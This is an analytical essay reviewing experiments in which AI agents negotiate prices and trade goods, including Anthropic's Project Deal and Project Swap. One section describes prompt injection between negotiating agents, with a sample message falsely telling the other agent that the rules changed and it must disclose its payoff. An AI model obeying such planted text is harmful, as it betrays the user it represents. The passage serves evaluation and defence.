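Such different offers can lead to similar totals because a trade can add to the group's total even when the person proposing it loses money. Suppose a blue chip is worth 20 cents to Ana and 90 cents to Ben, and a green chip is worth 50 cents to each of them. If Ana swaps one blue chip for one green chip, she gains 30 cents and Ben gains 40, for a total of 70 cents. If she gives five blue chips for one green, she loses 50 cents and Ben gains $4, for a total of $3.50. The second trade adds five times as much to the group's total, but Ana should never propose it. GPT-4o's total is therefore no evidence that it protects its own interests as well as a person does.

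According to the paper, a more aggressive counterpart could exploit a model that gives so much away. This is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it because people never traded with models. The Bayesian agents' success may not carry over to mixed groups, because these agents traded only with programs that accept any gain, however small.

In a survey after the games, 112 responses described maximising profit and 56 described cooperation, but no self-reported strategy correlated with how well people did. An evaluator who wants to know how people bargain should therefore look at their offers rather than rely on their own accounts.

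### What a weaker agent costs its user

Games between models become much more relevant when both sides of a negotiation delegate it to agents. Zhu and colleagues ran consumer price negotiations in which they gave the buyer's agent its user's budget and the seller's agent the wholesale cost. To estimate the disadvantage of having a weaker agent, they used DeepSeek-R1 playing against itself as the baseline, then replaced one side with GPT-3.5 or a small Qwen2.5 model.

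The average price rose by 1–2% when the buyer was weaker and fell by 7–14% when the seller was weaker. The paper and Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* both describe the second figure as lost profit, but the calculation compares prices, so the percentage loss of profit must be larger. If an item costs the seller $80 and normally sells for $100, a 14% lower price cuts the profit from $20 to $6, or by 70%. Across all the sellers' games, GPT-4.1 earned 13.3 times as much total profit as GPT-3.5.

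These percentages mostly reflect expensive homes. The average price in the comparison was about $1.4 million, so a few homes outweigh all the cars and electronics. The comparison also covers only the 39 negotiations that every pairing completed, so it excludes any losses to users when their agents failed to agree.

A weak agent can also make obvious financial errors. In an example from Stanford HAI, an agent acting for a buyer with $500 agreed to pay $900 for an iPhone that typically cost $1,000. A program outside the model could prevent this by blocking any deal over the budget.

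Such a program wouldn't help with two other problems. Some buyers kept asking for a lower price after the seller had named its minimum, until they reached the 30-round limit. Buyers with more money also bargained less, and the average discount varied by almost 9 percentage points across budgets. Part of that gap is unavoidable, because a buyer whose budget is below the retail price needs a discount to stay within it. A fairer test would compare a budget equal to the retail price with one 20% above it, since neither forces the agent to bargain.

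Zhu and colleagues used no people on either side of the trades, and GPT-4o estimated the wholesale costs. Their results support the claim that unequal agents produce unequal prices when models trade with each other. The price gap in a real shop could be quite different, especially with newer models.

Yale has publicised a larger comparison, with 15,000 simulated negotiations among five leading models, according to Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026). The university said the findings gave "some of the clearest answers yet" about which model wins and why, but did not name the models or the winner in its announcement. It may have been referring to the bilateral trade study by Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, since Bergemann and Ghili are at Yale and the study also compared five models. Without the underlying study, the announcement does not help in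 choosing an agent, and simulated negotiations between models would not show how any of the five performs against people.

### A competition with 180,000 negotiations

In most experiments, a few researchers write the agents' instructions. For *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) instead held a competition in which people from more than 40 countries wrote and refined prompts for their own agents. The agents then met in a round-robin tournament. They played over 180,000 negotiations, ranging from a simple sale to contracts with several terms.

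MIT Sloan's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* reports that agents with a warmer manner got better outcomes, although many participants had assumed that a ruthless agent would do best.

The tournament was large enough that the warmer agents' better results are unlikely to be luck, but it doesn't show that warmth caused them. Participants wrote their own prompts, and those who asked for a friendly agent may also have given better instructions about offers and limits. If many of the other agents were ruthless, a friendly agent may have closed deals that two ruthless agents would have lost, and its advantage could shrink if most agents were friendly.

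A controlled experiment would change only the agent's manner and keep the rest of the prompt the same. Vaccaro and Curhan (2026), in *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, propose doing this by setting an agent's warmth and dominance on scales from 0 to 100. They note that studies of people have conflicting findings. In one, warm messages led to worse results when the sides were dividing a fixed amount. In another, displays of positive emotion made people more likely to close deals and win concessions.

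Vaccaro and Curhan don't assume that people and agents will react in the same way. They want researchers to treat games between agents as informative about people but not interchangeable with human data, and to use a smaller set of human games to correct the larger set. The simplest correction can be written as

corrected estimate = A + (H − a)

where A is the effect in all the agent games, H is the effect in the human games, and a is the effect in agent games with the same scenarios as the human ones. Suppose a warm manner earns an agent $6 more across all the agent games. In the scenarios that people also played, it earns $5 more against agents and $2 more against people. The corrected estimate is 6 + (2 − 5) = $3.

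The number of human games this correction saves depends on how closely simulated and human results correlate across scenarios. If the correlation is r and agent games cost almost nothing, the best version of the correction needs about 1 − r² times as many human games as a study without simulation. That is 19% as many with a correlation of 0.9, and 75% with a correlation of 0.5. Researchers need to run some human games to estimate the correlation and find out whether simulation will reduce the number they need.

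### Attacks on the other agent

MIT Sloan also mentions new tactics in the competition that are unique to bargaining between agents. Prompt injection is a way to exploit a language model that has no close equivalent among people. Somebody places an instruction in text the model will read, to make it do something its user doesn't want. For example, Ben might write to Ana's agent that the rules have changed and every player must now state their disagreement payoff. A person would probably find this suspicious, but a model might obey, because rules and messages both reach it as text.

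If the trick works, Ben's agent gets a better price without having bargained better. An evaluator can't tell from the payoff whether an agent used a trick or bargained well, so they should search the messages for instructions aimed at the other agent and report those games separately. If the aim is to measure bargaining skill, it makes sense to exclude those games. For an agent that will deal with strangers, resisting such messages matters as much as bargaining skill, so the test should deliberately include some of them.

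Anthropic lists prompt injection and attempts to make agents reveal private information among the risks of future markets. The experiments in its offices involved colleagues who had little reason to attack one another.

### Selling real belongings

In *Project Deal*, agents traded real goods, and the owners had to accept the results. Claude interviewed each participating employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell or buy, their prices and how their agent should behave. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then posted offers and haggled in the company's chat system, and nobody could step in or approve a deal.

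Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel with the same people. Two runs used only Opus agents, and two mixed Opus with the weaker Haiku. Participants learned which run was real only after filling in a survey about all four. The real run was one of the all-Opus runs, so the deals that people carried out involved no Haiku agents. The differences between the prices that Opus and Haiku agents negotiated come largely from agreements that nobody had to honour.

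This matters little for how the agents behaved, since every run used the same interviews and the same goods. An Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold it to the same buyer for $38. On average, a person completed about two more deals with Opus than with Haiku. Opus was also about 7 percentage points more likely to sell a given item, but that difference was not quite statistically significant.

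Anthropic has less evidence for its conclusion that owners of weaker agents didn't notice their disadvantage. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the results of their Opus run and 11 those of their Haiku run, but that is too few people to tell whether owners notice the difference. The nearly identical fairness ratings are also hard to interpret, because the scale ran from unfair to one party to unfair to the other. If the two parties were the buyer and the seller, an Opus agent's good sales and good purchases would have pulled the average rating in opposite directions.

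Anthropic also found that the model mattered much more than the instructions. Some employees had asked for hard bargaining and others for a friendly approach. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but mainly because they had asked for higher prices in their interviews. Adjusting for this reduced the difference to about $1, which was no longer significant. Aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more, which was not significant either.

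This comparison is less clear than it looks, partly because models were assigned at random in the mixed runs but people chose their own instructions, and those who asked for toughness may have differed in other ways. The estimate for buyers is also imprecise. The p-value of 0.778 corresponds to a 95% interval from paying about $3.30 less to paying $4.50 more, so aggressive instructions could have saved buyers as much as Opus did ($2.45). Anthropic acknowledges some tension with a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, which found that how people prompted their agents affected the results.

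*Project Deal* shows that agents can run a small market among cooperative colleagues, and that a stronger model gets better prices there. Although 46% of the employees said they would pay for such a service, ordinary shoppers may be less enthusiastic, because the employees had volunteered and their employer gave them money to spend.

### Swapping books

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) was a more controlled sequel. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and told Claude in a short chat what they liked to read. Their agents then pitched the books and haggled with other people's agents to get each person a book they would enjoy.

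The researchers re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and different instructions. Again, the model affected an agent's results more than the instructions did. This is better evidence than the comparison in *Project Deal*, because the researchers varied the instructions themselves instead of relying on what each employee asked for. The conclusion still depends on the range of models and instructions they tested. Two very different models will usually produce a larger gap than two similar sets of instructions, and a serious mistake in the instructions, such as a wrong price limit, could matter more than any change of model.

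*Project Swap* also compared each participant's preference ranking of ten books with their agent's prediction of it. The two rankings agreed on 61% of pairs of books, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for a five-minute chat, but an agent would still choose the wrong book of a pair about four times in ten, however well it traded.

The agents traded well, and the market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about the people they represented. The same problem had appeared in *Project Deal*, where one employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Most bargaining games can't reveal this weakness because they give the agent its values as exact numbers. An evaluator could test for it by replacing the payoff table with a short conversation between the agent and a person, then scoring the deal by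 values the person had written down beforehand.
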